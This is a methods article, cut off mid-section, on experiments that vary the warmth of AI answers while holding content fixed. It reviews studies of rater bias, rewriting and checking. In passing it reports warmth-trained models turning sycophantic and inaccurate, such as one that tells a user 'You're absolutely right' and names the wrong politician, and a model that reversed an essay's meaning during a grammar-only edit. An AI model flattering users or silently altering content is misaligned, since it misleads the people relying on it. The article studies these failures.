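# Experiments that change the tone of an AI answer while keeping its content the same

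## Why separating tone from content takes an experiment

Tone experiments on AI answers measure how much the wording of an answer changes how people respond to it. The researcher writes the same answer in a warm, a neutral and a cold tone, gives the versions to readers, and compares their ratings or choices. In one variant, a warm and a flat answer contain the same factual error, and the researcher counts how many readers accept it. Psychologists were running related studies on teachers in the 1970s. The recent interest comes largely from developers using people's opinions of answers to train AI models.

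Tone here means the warmth or coldness of the wording. Content means what the answer claims and recommends, how much certainty it expresses, and its stance, which is whether it agrees with or approves of what the user said or did. Suppose a user with two months of savings asks whether to quit a job with nothing else lined up. "Find another job first" and "I'm sorry work has been so hard. I'd find another job first" give the same advice in different tones. "I'm sorry work has been so hard, and you're right to walk out" is just as warm as the second answer, but it approves of quitting, which changes the stance and therefore the content.

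### Preference labels

A preference label records which of two answers a person preferred. Developers collect these labels in bulk and often use them to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people will like. They then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a reward model can reproduce whatever tendencies led to the raters' choices, since the labels don't include reasons. If raters merely like warm answers, training makes chatbots warmer, which may be harmless, but if warmth also leads raters to accept weak or wrong answers, training can reinforce those answers too.

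We can't tell which of these is happening from existing labels. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an analysis from April 2025, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' answers. A language model sorted the answers into five tones, and "very positive" answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But the sample answers differ in more than tone. The very positive one, about James Dean's dog, has emojis, anecdotes and a list of sources, while the neutral one is a failed attempt at a word puzzle. When the analysts added length and formatting to their regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone fell by about a third, and they warn that positive sentiment may also go along with better answers.

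Stance raises the same difficulty. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded answers in three sets of human preference data for how far they validated the user. The share of pairs in which people preferred the more validating answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less validating one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset and 1.5 in another. This is a modest preference for agreement, but nobody had held the rest of the answer fixed, and the grades did not measure warmth.

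### The causal effect of tone

The causal effect of tone on a reader is the difference between the judgments that reader would give the same answer in two tones. Write *Y*ᵢ(warm, *c*) for the rating that reader *i* would give to content *c* in a warm version, and *Y*ᵢ(cold, *c*) for the rating in a cold one. Then

effect for reader *i* = *Y*ᵢ(warm, *c*) − *Y*ᵢ(cold, *c*)

If a reader would rate the warm version of an answer 4 out of 5 and the cold version 3, the warm tone raises that reader's rating by 1 point. Researchers can't cleanly measure both ratings from the same person, because someone who has read the warm version already knows the answer when they read the cold one. They can instead estimate the average effect over many readers by showing the warm version to some and the cold version to others, then subtracting the mean cold rating from the mean warm rating.

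The subtraction works only if the two groups would have given similar ratings to the same text. Without random assignment, they might not. Anxious users, for example, may draw warmer replies from a chatbot and also be easier to reassure, in which case warm replies would score well even if tone had no effect. Randomly assigning readers to versions makes the groups match on average in age, mood, expertise and leniency, and in traits that nobody measured.

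Random assignment makes the groups of readers similar on average, but it doesn't make the texts similar. A researcher who collects a hundred warm answers and a hundred cold ones and hands them out at random will still misestimate the effect of tone if the warm answers happen to be better informed. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, call this way of choosing texts naive. Their example is social media posts with and without profanity, which may also differ in topic.

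Features of language tend to occur together. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so comparing optimistic texts with others captures some of the effect of both. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) therefore distinguishes between a feature's natural and isolated effects. The natural effect includes the effect of everything that usually accompanies the feature. The isolated effect is the feature's effect when the rest of the language has the same distribution whether or not the feature is present.

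Whether a researcher should measure the natural or the isolated effect depends on the question. A company about to release a warmer chatbot might reasonably want the natural effect, since its users will get the warmth along with any extra length and reassurance that come with it. *Text-Transport* also defends natural effects because optimism stripped of positive emotion is hard to interpret. A researcher who wants to know whether tone by itself sways judgment needs the isolated effect, which the experiments here aim to measure.

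Changing the tone of a text changes some of its words, so exactly the same text can't appear in two tones. In Ben-Michael and Branson's formal version of this point, the feature of interest is a function of the text, so any given text either has it or lacks it, and no one can switch the feature while holding the entire text fixed. Researchers can instead name the other features that matter and hold those fixed. For a tone experiment, these include claims, recommendations, certainty and stance.

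Close matching also has a drawback. Ben-Michael and Branson describe a study of bystanders that used four professionally produced videos of a crime, varying the race of the victim and perpetrator but keeping details such as the location constant. The comparison is fairly clean, but it uses only four videos, and other depictions of crimes might give a different result. Likewise, a tone experiment that uses three closely matched answers might get a different result with other answers.

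### Chatbots and physicians

A well-known medical study shows how little a raw difference in ratings can reveal about its cause. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 randomly chosen questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer the public's health questions. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three licensed health professionals read the physician's answer and the chatbot's in random order, without being told which was which. They preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot's answers 3.65 for empathy, against 2.15 for the physicians', and 4.13 for quality, against 3.26.

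Bedside manner may not explain this finding, because the chatbot's answers also differed from the physicians' in length and advice. The chatbot's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, and the research team notes that evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy. When someone asked about bleach splashed in an eye, the physician wrote that the patient would be fine, recommended flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot said it was sorry to hear about the accident, but it also explained how to rinse the eye, for at least 15 minutes, and which symptoms called for a doctor. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer, and they may have preferred it for its sympathy or for its more detailed instructions.

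In another example, a patient had been coughing for three or four weeks. The physician suggested a decongestant and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to a health care provider. Only one evaluator in three preferred the chatbot's answer. One case is weak evidence, but specific medical advice probably has some influence on medical professionals.

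Many similar studies followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, found 15, of which 13 reported higher empathy ratings for AI. The pooled advantage was 0.87 standard deviations. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and got 1.02. They noted that the AI answers were generally longer and more detailed, and they found no randomized trials. Pooling makes the estimate more precise, but it still combines the effects of every difference between AI and human authors, including length and detail.

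### Crossing the author with the label

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, reused 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues, along with the chatbot's and the physician's answers to each. They recruited members of the public online. Each participant read one question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read the chatbot's or the physician's answer, and separately randomized whether the answer was attributed to a chatbot or a physician. The final sample had 1,454 people, and their mean empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5 were as follows.

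| Actual author | Readers believed a physician wrote it | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

Within each column, the text made a difference of about one point, whichever label it carried. Within each row, the belief about the source made a difference of about a third of a point or less, in favor of the supposed physician. Because each row compares the same texts under two labels, the content is constant, and the difference is close to a clean causal estimate of the label's effect.

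Exclusions may also have biased the comparison between the "physician" and "chatbot" labels. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and kept only those who passed an attention check, remembered the stated author and could summarize the question. The people they kept included 978 who had been told the author was a physician and 476 who had been told it was a chatbot. This gap could simply reflect unequal assignment. But if many more people in the chatbot groups failed the checks, the groups may no longer match, despite the random assignment.

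The one-point difference between the texts is also causal, in the sense that readers were assigned to texts at random, but it can't be attributed to any single feature of the texts. Eleven research assistants scored each answer for 13 features without knowing who had written it, and the chatbot's answers differed from the physicians' on 12. The chatbot's answers validated the patient's feelings more (by 0.79 standard deviations), had more structure (1.38), contained more biomedical information (1.28) and seemed far less hurried (1.82). Validation is a matter of tone or, in some phrasings, of stance, while biomedical information is content. Any of these differences could have raised the ratings, and some of the largest were in the features that have least to do with warmth.

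Ruben and colleagues also found that some groups of features predicted empathy ratings among the chatbot's answers, including one with validation and reassurance and another with unhurried and collaborative language. This narrows the possible explanations a little, but the answers also differed in other ways. To measure the effect of validation, researchers have to compare an answer with a version that adds validation and changes nothing else.

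### A warm and a cold instructor

The classic template for such experiments comes from social psychology. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) filmed two interviews of about seven minutes with the same man, a Belgian psychology instructor who spoke English with a marked French accent. He was warm and friendly in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched one of the films, then rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

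Students who saw the warm interview liked him much better than those who saw the cold one, 5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale. Most of the first group found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the second found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the second found it irritating.

This is the halo effect, in which a general impression, such as liking, alters judgments of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had named it in 1920. A weak form would be unsurprising, since people who like a stranger guess favorably about what they don't know. Nisbett and Wilson argued for a strong form, in which the impression changes judgments even of qualities that people can observe and could assess independently.

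It takes an experiment to show a halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality changes their rating of another. Ratings of different qualities nearly always correlate, but the qualities themselves may go together. Pleasant people, for example, may really be better looking on average. Ayers and colleagues found a correlation of 0.59 between the quality and empathy ratings of physicians' answers. That could be a halo effect, but it could equally be that a physician who takes care over a reply makes it both kinder and more informative.

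The argument depends on the instructor having looked and sounded the same in both films, but he might have smiled more in the warm one. So Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two. With so few students, a small real difference could have gone unnoticed. The silent films also couldn't show whether his accent had changed, and the researchers admitted it might have been less harsh when he was being friendly.

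The students did not realize this had happened. Most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor had not affected their other ratings. One insisted, "Before he even began talking, I made my judgment about his appearance." Students who had seen the cold film tended to reverse cause and effect, believing that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. Researchers should therefore give little weight to raters' claims that the tone of an answer did not sway them. Telling raters to ignore the tone may not help much either.

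The study is an imperfect model for tone experiments because the two interviews differed in what the instructor said as well as how he said it. In the warm one, he encouraged discussion and set papers that students seemed to enjoy. In the cold one, he allowed little discussion and gave weekly quizzes because he did not trust students to do the reading. Students could have preferred the warm instructor for his teaching policies alone. Only the attributes they rated stayed constant, so the experiment shows that liking an instructor affects how students rate his accent. It doesn't show whether a warm manner would have made them like him if his policies had been the same. Other experiments, with lectures, avoided this problem by varying delivery and content separately. Keeping content the same matters even more for written AI answers, because people rate their accuracy or usefulness, which depends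 on content that a careless change of tone would alter.

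## Deciding what may change and writing the warm, neutral and cold versions

Before writing anything, a researcher has to decide what every version of an answer will share. Each version must have exactly the same claims, recommendation, degree of certainty, stance and order of points. Greetings, expressions of sympathy, pronouns, contractions, punctuation and sentence rhythm may vary.

### What stays fixed

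Suppose a tenant asks about leaving an apartment early. The answer is that the lease runs until June, that the landlord will probably accept a replacement tenant, and that the tenant should ask in writing. The researcher lists two claims, one of them hedged with "probably," and one recommendation. The researcher also records that the answer includes no opinion on whether moving out is wise, and that the bad news about June comes first.

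Warm wording can easily change any of these. "I'm sure your landlord will understand" turns a probability into a certainty. "You deserve a place you love" expresses approval of the move. A friendly writer may also open with the replacement tenant and leave June for later. A reader who meets the hopeful part first may come away more hopeful, even though the claims are the same in either order. Order is easy to keep fixed, so it belongs on the list too.

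Certainty is probably the hardest thing to hold constant, because English uses many of the same words for doubt and for politeness. "You might want to ask in writing" can be a polite instruction, but some readers will think the step is optional. The safest approach is to choose the words that express certainty once, such as "probably" and "should," and copy them into every version.

### Borderline phrases

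Some warm phrases are harmless in one answer but add content in another. "Great question!" is praise for something the user did, so on a strict reading it expresses a stance. Most readers probably take it as a courtesy, and it usually adds no information about the topic. But if someone asks which tea flushes toxins from the liver, "Great question!" suggests that some tea does. Specific praise is riskier still, because praising a choice can amount to recommending it, as in "It's smart of you to get a second opinion."

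"Your feelings make sense" implies that the feelings are reasonable, which "I'm sorry you're upset" does not. How much this matters depends on the reason for the feelings. Telling a patient that it makes sense to be nervous before surgery adds very little to the content of the answer, but telling a user that it makes sense to be angry with their sister implies that the sister did something wrong. Whether she did may be exactly what the user wants to know. "That sounds like a painful argument" is just as kind and doesn't imply that either person was wrong.

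An offer of more help usually makes no claim about the subject, but "I can help you write a complaint" suggests that complaining is a good idea. In a live chat, even a general offer could lead people to ask more questions, which would leave the warm group better informed. The researcher can leave the offer out of the warm version or add a plain one to the neutral and cold versions.

A warm version can soften the wording of bad news without changing the news itself. For example, "I'm afraid the lease runs until June" makes the same claim as "The lease runs until June." "Leaving before June could be tricky" doesn't, because a tenant could read it without realizing that the lease is binding. Adding a consolation, such as "At least rents are falling," also changes the content because it makes a new claim.

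If a researcher is unsure whether a phrase adds content, they can show each version to different readers and ask them all the same question, such as how likely the landlord is to agree. If the readers' estimates differ by version, the phrase probably does add content.

### Why three tones tell more than two

An experiment with only a warm and a cold version can't show whether warmth helped or coldness hurt. Suppose readers rate the warm version of an answer 4.0 for usefulness and the cold version 3.1, a difference of 0.9 points. If a neutral version scores 3.9, warmth added only 0.1 and coldness took away 0.8. This matters to a developer deciding whether to make a polite chatbot warmer. The neutral version could also score higher than both of the others, which an experiment without one would miss.

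Another weakness of comparing a warm version with a neutral one is that ordinary chatbot prose already seems fairly warm. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people either a warm or a neutral chatbot to help them answer factual questions. On a seven-point scale, people rated the warm chatbot 5.66 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78, which is above the midpoint of 4. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found a similar result with 407 people, who gave the neutral assistants an average of 4.49. Both experiments therefore compared a mildly warm chatbot with a warmer one. If such a comparison finds no effect, the two tones may have been too similar, and adding a cold version helps by widening the range.

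"Cold" needs a definition as well. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) describes its cold style as direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which another researcher might call neutral. The cold instructor in Nisbett and Wilson's film was openly distrustful. A reader who sees only the word "cold" can't tell which of these very different treatments an experiment used.

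The neutral version has to match the others in everything but tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, had GPT-4o write an empathetic and a non-empathetic answer to each question, with similar length and substance. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then wrote a short neutral answer. This suited their aim of testing whether automated measures of empathy agreed with human ratings, but in a tone experiment the neutral answers would have differed from the others in length and in which model wrote them, as well as in tone.

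### Warmth as a bundle of cues

Warm prose combines many cues, and researchers choose different ones. In *Personalized to Persuade*, the warm assistant opened with praise for the question and used emojis. Ibrahim and colleagues banned emojis and most greetings from their warm texts and called for empathy, reassurance, contractions and the word "we." The two styles have little in common, so two experiments could both report an effect of warmth while testing different things.

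A bundle also makes results hard to explain. When the assistant in *Personalized to Persuade* didn't tailor its explanations to people's backgrounds, the warm form persuaded them less than the neutral form. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, or that the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade. Every warm answer contained both emojis and praise, so the experiment can't test these two possibilities separately.

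To find out which cue matters, a researcher can vary each one separately. With sympathy, praise and emojis each present or absent, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of every answer. The average effect of emojis is the mean rating of the four versions with emojis minus the mean rating of the four without. Each further cue doubles the number of versions, so five cues need 32. A smaller design uses the neutral version, the full warm version, and warm versions that each lack one cue, which makes five versions for three cues. It shows what each cue adds when the others are present, but not what it would do alone.

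### Ways of making the versions

Editing by hand gives the writer the most control, since they can check each word against the list. But it's slow, and a writer who expects people to dislike cold answers may unintentionally make those answers clumsy. Hand editing works best for small changes. A fact can often be changed with a single word, but a change of tone may affect every sentence. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested automated judges by changing one important fact per answer by hand, for example by turning "always" into "never," and by having a language model rewrite the answers in a sarcastic tone.

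Another option is to add a warm, neutral or cold opening and closing to the answer and leave its body unchanged. The claims in the body stay identical, so the researcher has to check only the added phrases. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, an experiment on dialect, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) combined 14 warm phrases, such as "I'd be happy to help," with 14 expressions of moderate confidence, such as "I would say it's," to make 196 openings. A language model translated these into African American English. The researchers then showed the translations to groups of five readers and kept only phrases that at least four of the five recognized as that dialect.

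In a tone experiment, giving the warm and cold openings the same confidence phrases keeps the warm ones from sounding more certain, and a panel of readers can reject openings that don't sound as warm or cold as intended.

Fixed openings leave the tone of the body unchanged, so a friendly greeting may introduce several paragraphs of flat prose. The same phrase also has to suit every question, and "Amazing question!" would be insensitive if the user's dog had just died. People who read several answers will probably notice the repetition.

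A language model can quickly produce hundreds of versions with the tone changed throughout, but it may also change the content, especially if the instructions are careless. For the warm versions, Ibrahim and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write "as if spoken by someone's closest and most supportive friend." They told it to preserve all factual details, keep additions short and introduce no new formatting, but also to reassure users and validate their feelings. A model following these instructions may tell worried users that things will work out, which is a prediction, or that their reaction is justified, which is a stance.

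Feuer and colleagues told their model not to change or remove any factual claims, which left it free to add some. A safer prompt would include the list of fixed content, forbid additions, and ask for sympathy rather than reassurance or validation.

The text each version is made from also matters. Ibrahim and colleagues made their warm texts from the original answers, then made the cold texts by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Anything the warm rewrite had added or lost could therefore carry over into the cold one. Making both from the same neutral answer avoids this but creates a smaller problem, because the rewriting model may introduce characteristic vocabulary and punctuation into the warm and cold versions but not the neutral one. If the model also rephrases the neutral answer without changing its tone, all three versions should share these traits.

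Researchers can also combine methods. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan and colleagues sampled neutral answers from GPT-4.1 and had the model rewrite them warmly, so that conversational style would be the only difference. They then opened every warm answer with "Amazing question!" and closed it with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. They also removed a few words and links by hand so that the correct and incorrect answers to each question had a similar structure. The answers are consistent, but the standard closing made an offer of help part of the warm treatment.

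Researchers can write every version from a shared list of facts, so that none has to be the original. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) did this in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* for eight money problems, such as whether to buy travel insurance. For each problem, they outlined the facts, figures, main trade-off and direction of the recommendation. They turned the outline into advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and a member of an online forum, and checked by hand that all three versions had the same information and were of comparable length. The 285 American adults who took part rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures.

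This design keeps the figures and the basic advice constant, but Kapadia and colleagues let more vary than a tone experiment should. The AI style weighed the options and ended with a conditional recommendation, while the forum style opened with an anecdote or an opinion and ended with a direct recommendation. The conditional recommendation is less certain, an anecdote adds claims about someone's experience, and the points come in a different order. People also rated the AI style slightly higher for acknowledging risks, by 0.17 standard deviations, although both styles drew on the same facts. The researchers acknowledge that they varied several features of style together and can't isolate the effect of any one. To adapt their method for tone, the skeleton would also have to specify the certainty, the order and the type of reasoning.

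Shi and colleagues used a simpler form of this idea for questions with a known answer. They supplied the correct answer when generating both the empathetic and non-empathetic versions, to keep empathy separate from correctness.

All of these methods produce finished texts. To study how people behave when they can ask follow-up questions, researchers can use a live chat with scripted arguments. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people read that experts wanted to set aside a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. They then chatted with an assistant, running on GPT-5.4, that argued against the experts. The researchers wrote the arguments in advance and used the same ones in every condition. Each reply followed a template of a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the person to reconsider the budget. The warm assistant used the same template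 with its praise and emojis added. The researchers also gave participants questions to ask and set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero.

Even with these precautions, people who ask different questions read different texts, and the researcher can check the texts only afterward. The warm answers were also easier to read than the neutral ones. *The Decision to Verify* had even less control after the first answer, because chatbots with different instructions answered any follow-up questions live.

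When people rate written answers, the best compromise is probably to write the content list, have a model draft all three versions from it, and correct every draft by hand. Fixed openings are safer when even a small change of content would spoil the comparison, as in experiments with planted errors. Live chat suits studies of the conversation itself.

### Why answers from a warm model won't do

If researchers skip the rewriting and instead collect answers from two chatbots, one ordinary and one trained to be warm, the answers may differ in content as well as tone because each chatbot writes its own. Comparing physicians and ChatGPT has the same problem.

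In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured how far the content can drift. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection and had GPT-4o rewrite all 3,667 answers in a warmer tone. To check the content, they compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models on the warm rewrites and tested each model before and after with questions on trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

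Even if all 50 of the checked texts were faithful, up to 6% of the rewrites could be flawed, at the 95% confidence level, which would be more than 200 of the 3,667. That may be tolerable in training data. A tone experiment with 40 questions has only 120 versions, so the researcher can check them all.

Warm training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points for medical questions and 4.9 for trivia. When the user's message included a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The warm models' answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877.

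These changes can occur together, as in one example from the 2025 preprint. Asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, a warm model apologized for a mix-up, told the user "You're absolutely right" and named John Swinney. In fact, Alex Salmond resigned and Swinney succeeded him. If people rated this answer below a correct and neutral one, we would learn little about warmth. Using only questions that both models answered correctly would remove the errors, but the answers could still differ in their caveats, emphasis and advice.

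Telling an ordinary chatbot to answer warmly can also change the content of its answers. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models warmth instructions without further training, accuracy often fell, though the drop was smaller and less consistent than in models trained to be warm. Rewriting a finished answer is safer because the researcher can compare the new version with the original line by line.

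Further training of any kind might have caused the errors, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. The effect of cold training ranged from 3 percentage points more errors to 13 points fewer, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. The researchers concluded that warmth was probably responsible, but acknowledged that the warm and cold training texts may have differed in other ways.

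In October 2026, Shi and colleagues disputed this conclusion, arguing that the study lacked a control in which models trained on the same conversations with their original answers. They built a larger version of the dataset, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the original answers or warm rewrites of them. Training on the original answers often harmed performance at least as much as training on the warm ones. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a set of school math problems by 14 percentage points, while training on the warm rewrites raised it by 2. On a test of common misconceptions, both kinds of training lowered that model's score by 9 points. The researchers attribute the harm to the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions.

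Their results still allow for some effect of warmth. On trivia, Llama lost 6 points after training on warm answers and 2 after training on the original answers, and a Qwen model lost 9 and 5. A DeepSeek model showed the reverse, losing 5 points after warm training and 14 after training on the original answers.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. If training on these conversations were enough to damage a model, the cold rewrites should have done more harm than they did. But Ibrahim and colleagues tried cold training only on larger models, and small ones may be more easily damaged. Their smallest model was the only one to lose general knowledge after warm training. The cold rewrites also differ from the original answers because GPT-4o made them more concise. Training the larger models on the original answers would help show whether the conversations alone can cause damage.

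Both teams found that models often gave different answers after further training. Whatever the cause, someone preparing texts for a tone experiment can't use a retrained model to produce the same content in a new tone.

### An example: pasta at 1,500 meters

A user has just moved to a town at an altitude of 1,500 m and invited the new neighbors to dinner. The pasta was still hard after the cooking time on the package, the dinner was a failure, and the user asks why. Air pressure falls with altitude, which lowers the boiling point of water. The researcher writes down the content of the answer, in order:

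1. The altitude is probably the reason.
2. At 1,500 m, water boils at about 95 °C instead of 100 °C.
3. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook.
4. The user should boil it a few minutes past the time on the package and taste it before draining.

The answer takes no position on how well the user cooked. These three versions all follow the list:

| Tone | Version | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | I'm so sorry dinner with your new neighbors went wrong. The altitude's probably the reason. Up at 1,500 meters, water boils at about 95 degrees Celsius instead of 100, so pasta takes longer to cook. Boil it a few minutes past the time on the package, and taste it before draining. I hope your next dinner's a happier one! | 59 |
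| Neutral | The altitude is probably the reason. At 1,500 meters, water boils at about 95 degrees Celsius instead of 100, so pasta takes longer to cook. Boil it a few minutes past the time on the package, and taste it before draining. | 41 |
| Cold | Altitude, probably. At 1,500 meters, water boils at about 95 degrees Celsius instead of 100. Pasta therefore takes longer to cook. Boil it a few minutes past the time on the package. Taste it before draining. | 36 |

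All three versions keep the word "probably" and the same figures. The warm version begins with sympathy for something the user reported and ends by expressing a hope, without promising anything. These two sentences add 18 words, making it 44% longer than the neutral version, so length is a confound. To test the two cues separately, the researcher could write one version with only the sympathy and another with only the hope.

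A less careful warm version might include "Don't worry, this happens to everyone who moves to the mountains! You did everything right, and it's an easy fix." This sounds kind, but it includes the false claim that everyone who moves to the mountains has this problem, as well as claims that the user cooked correctly and that the remedy will be easy.

The cold version is harder to write because people often show coldness through blame or impatience, which can change the content. In "Obviously it's the altitude. You should have looked this up," the word "obviously" replaces "probably," which makes the claim more certain, and the second sentence adds a criticism of the user. Without blame or impatience, the writer has to use short sentences and leave out sympathy. Some readers may find the result only slightly colder than the neutral version, so the researcher needs to measure how cold it seems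 before using it.

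## Checking that a rewrite changed only the tone

The researcher checks the versions before the main experiment begins. The first and easiest check is to compare them claim by claim. Readers then judge whether the versions mean the same thing, and other readers rate their warmth. Further ratings cover qualities that should not have changed.

### Comparing the claims

For each version, the researcher marks every entry on the content list from the writing stage as unchanged, stronger, weaker, missing or moved. Then they match each sentence of the version to an entry on the list. A sentence with no match is either pure tone, such as a greeting, or an added claim, such as "it's an easy fix." The first check would miss added claims because it covers only what is on the list. Ideally, a second person repeats the comparison without seeing the first person's marks.

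Errors in synthetic rewrites are easy to miss because the prose is fluent. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with an expert's comments on each, and asked for several kinds of revision. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps" America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked to fix only the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and made the conclusion firmer by leaving out "perhaps."

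Abdulhai and colleagues also compared the models' revisions with the students' own, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a point in space. The models moved the essays farther than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. They also roughly doubled the amount of emotional language, both positive and negative, so a rewrite meant to be neutral may become more emotional. However, the expert's comments often called for changes of substance, so a model given only an instruction about tone may change less.

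*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful test for doubtful cases. A rewrite fails if any possible evidence could support one wording but not the other. Changing "our method is 20% better" to "our method is approximately 20% better" fails, because a result of 21% would fit only the second. Adding "fantastic" before "method" passes, because no evidence could show whether a method is fantastic.

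A tone experiment needs a stricter version of this test. Wu and colleagues treat replacing "consistently outperforms" with "arguably outperforms" as only a change of tone, but "arguably" makes the claim less certain, and certainty is part of the content. The test also doesn't cover advice or stance. For advice, the researcher can ask whether people following the two versions would do the same thing. For stance, they can ask whether each version would leave the user believing that the assistant approved of their choice.

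### Asking blind readers

People who wrote or edited the versions know what each sentence was supposed to mean, so they may overlook what it implies. The next check therefore needs readers who don't know the hypothesis or which version came first. These readers can't be completely blind, because they will notice that one version is warmer.

Wu and colleagues checked whether scientific claims kept their meaning after a language model was told to change only their style. Four language-technology researchers from the team compared each original with its rewrite. They could see which words had changed, but not which type of rewrite it was. They made 391 judgments about 282 claims, and in 81.8% of them they found the meaning preserved. The rate was 90.0% when the model had only inserted one decorative word, such as "notably," and 74.5% when it had rewritten the claim to impress reviewers.

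For rewrites in a cautious tone, the figure was 78.1%, which is probably too high. Before sampling, the team excluded rewrites that put a hedge just before a number or comparison, as in "roughly 30%." These made up about a quarter of the cautious rewrites.

Two annotators judged 109 of the claims, and they agreed on 78.9% of them. This sounds high, but people who nearly always give the same answer will often agree by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

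κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, 83% of the judgments were "preserved." Two people who answered at random, but chose "preserved" 83% of the time, would agree on 0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.718 of the claims. The observed agreement was 0.789, so kappa is (0.789 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718) ≈ 0.25, which is low.

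Wu and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the lopsided answers, which leave little room for agreement above chance. They also report a much higher value of 0.71 for Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and puts it at only 28% here.

These results are still a concern for tone experiments, because the check is meant to find bad rewrites and the annotators often disagreed about which ones were bad. The published percentages imply that both annotators found the meaning preserved in 79 of the 109 claims, both found it changed in 7, and they disagreed about 23. They therefore agreed on fewer than a quarter of the 30 rewrites that at least one of them considered faulty. Individual annotators also differed greatly in strictness, finding a change in 4.7% to 32.7% of their judgments.

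One reader's approval is weak evidence that a rewrite changed only the tone. Several readers should judge each pair of answers, and the researcher should reexamine any pair that even one reader marks as different in content, since that reader may have noticed a real change. Including some pairs whose content was deliberately changed also helps. If readers miss half of these changes, their approval of the other pairs is not very reassuring.

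### Rating the warmth

A manipulation check measures whether people perceive the intended difference between versions. In a tone experiment, readers might rate each answer from 1 (very cold) to 7 (very warm). Different people should judge the answers' usefulness or accuracy, because a question about warmth draws attention to the tone.

For the video experiment in *Effective Information Provision About the Side Effects of Treatment for Malignant Lymphoma*, Labrie, van Dulmen and colleagues (2019) wrote a script for a cancer consultation and asked physicians and patients how realistic it was. They made different versions by inserting set phrases, some that expressed caring and others, such as "first" and "second," that gave the information more structure. Another team had already tested the caring phrases. Labrie and colleagues tested the structuring phrases, among others, by having 63 people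 read excerpts, rate them from 1 to 10 and explain their ratings. Participants didn't always notice which excerpts were structured, so the researchers made the structuring phrases more explicit before filming.

In a later pilot, 53 people each watched one of the 12 finished videos and rated the physician's empathy at 7.57 out of 10 on average. This average combines videos with and without the caring phrases, so it can't show whether the phrases made the physician seem more empathetic. It is also high enough that the phrases may have had little room to raise it. Only a few people saw each video, and the researchers did not compare the groups.

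A tone experiment should compare the ratings item by item. Even if warm versions score higher on average, an item doesn't test tone if its warm version seems no warmer than its neutral one. The number of readers limits how small a difference this comparison can detect. If ratings of one version have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 20 readers per version give a margin of error of about 0.9 points on the difference between two versions, and 40 readers reduce it to about 0.7. For 40 items in three tones, 40 readers per version means 4,800 ratings, or 240 people who each rate 20 answers.

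### Rating what should have stayed the same

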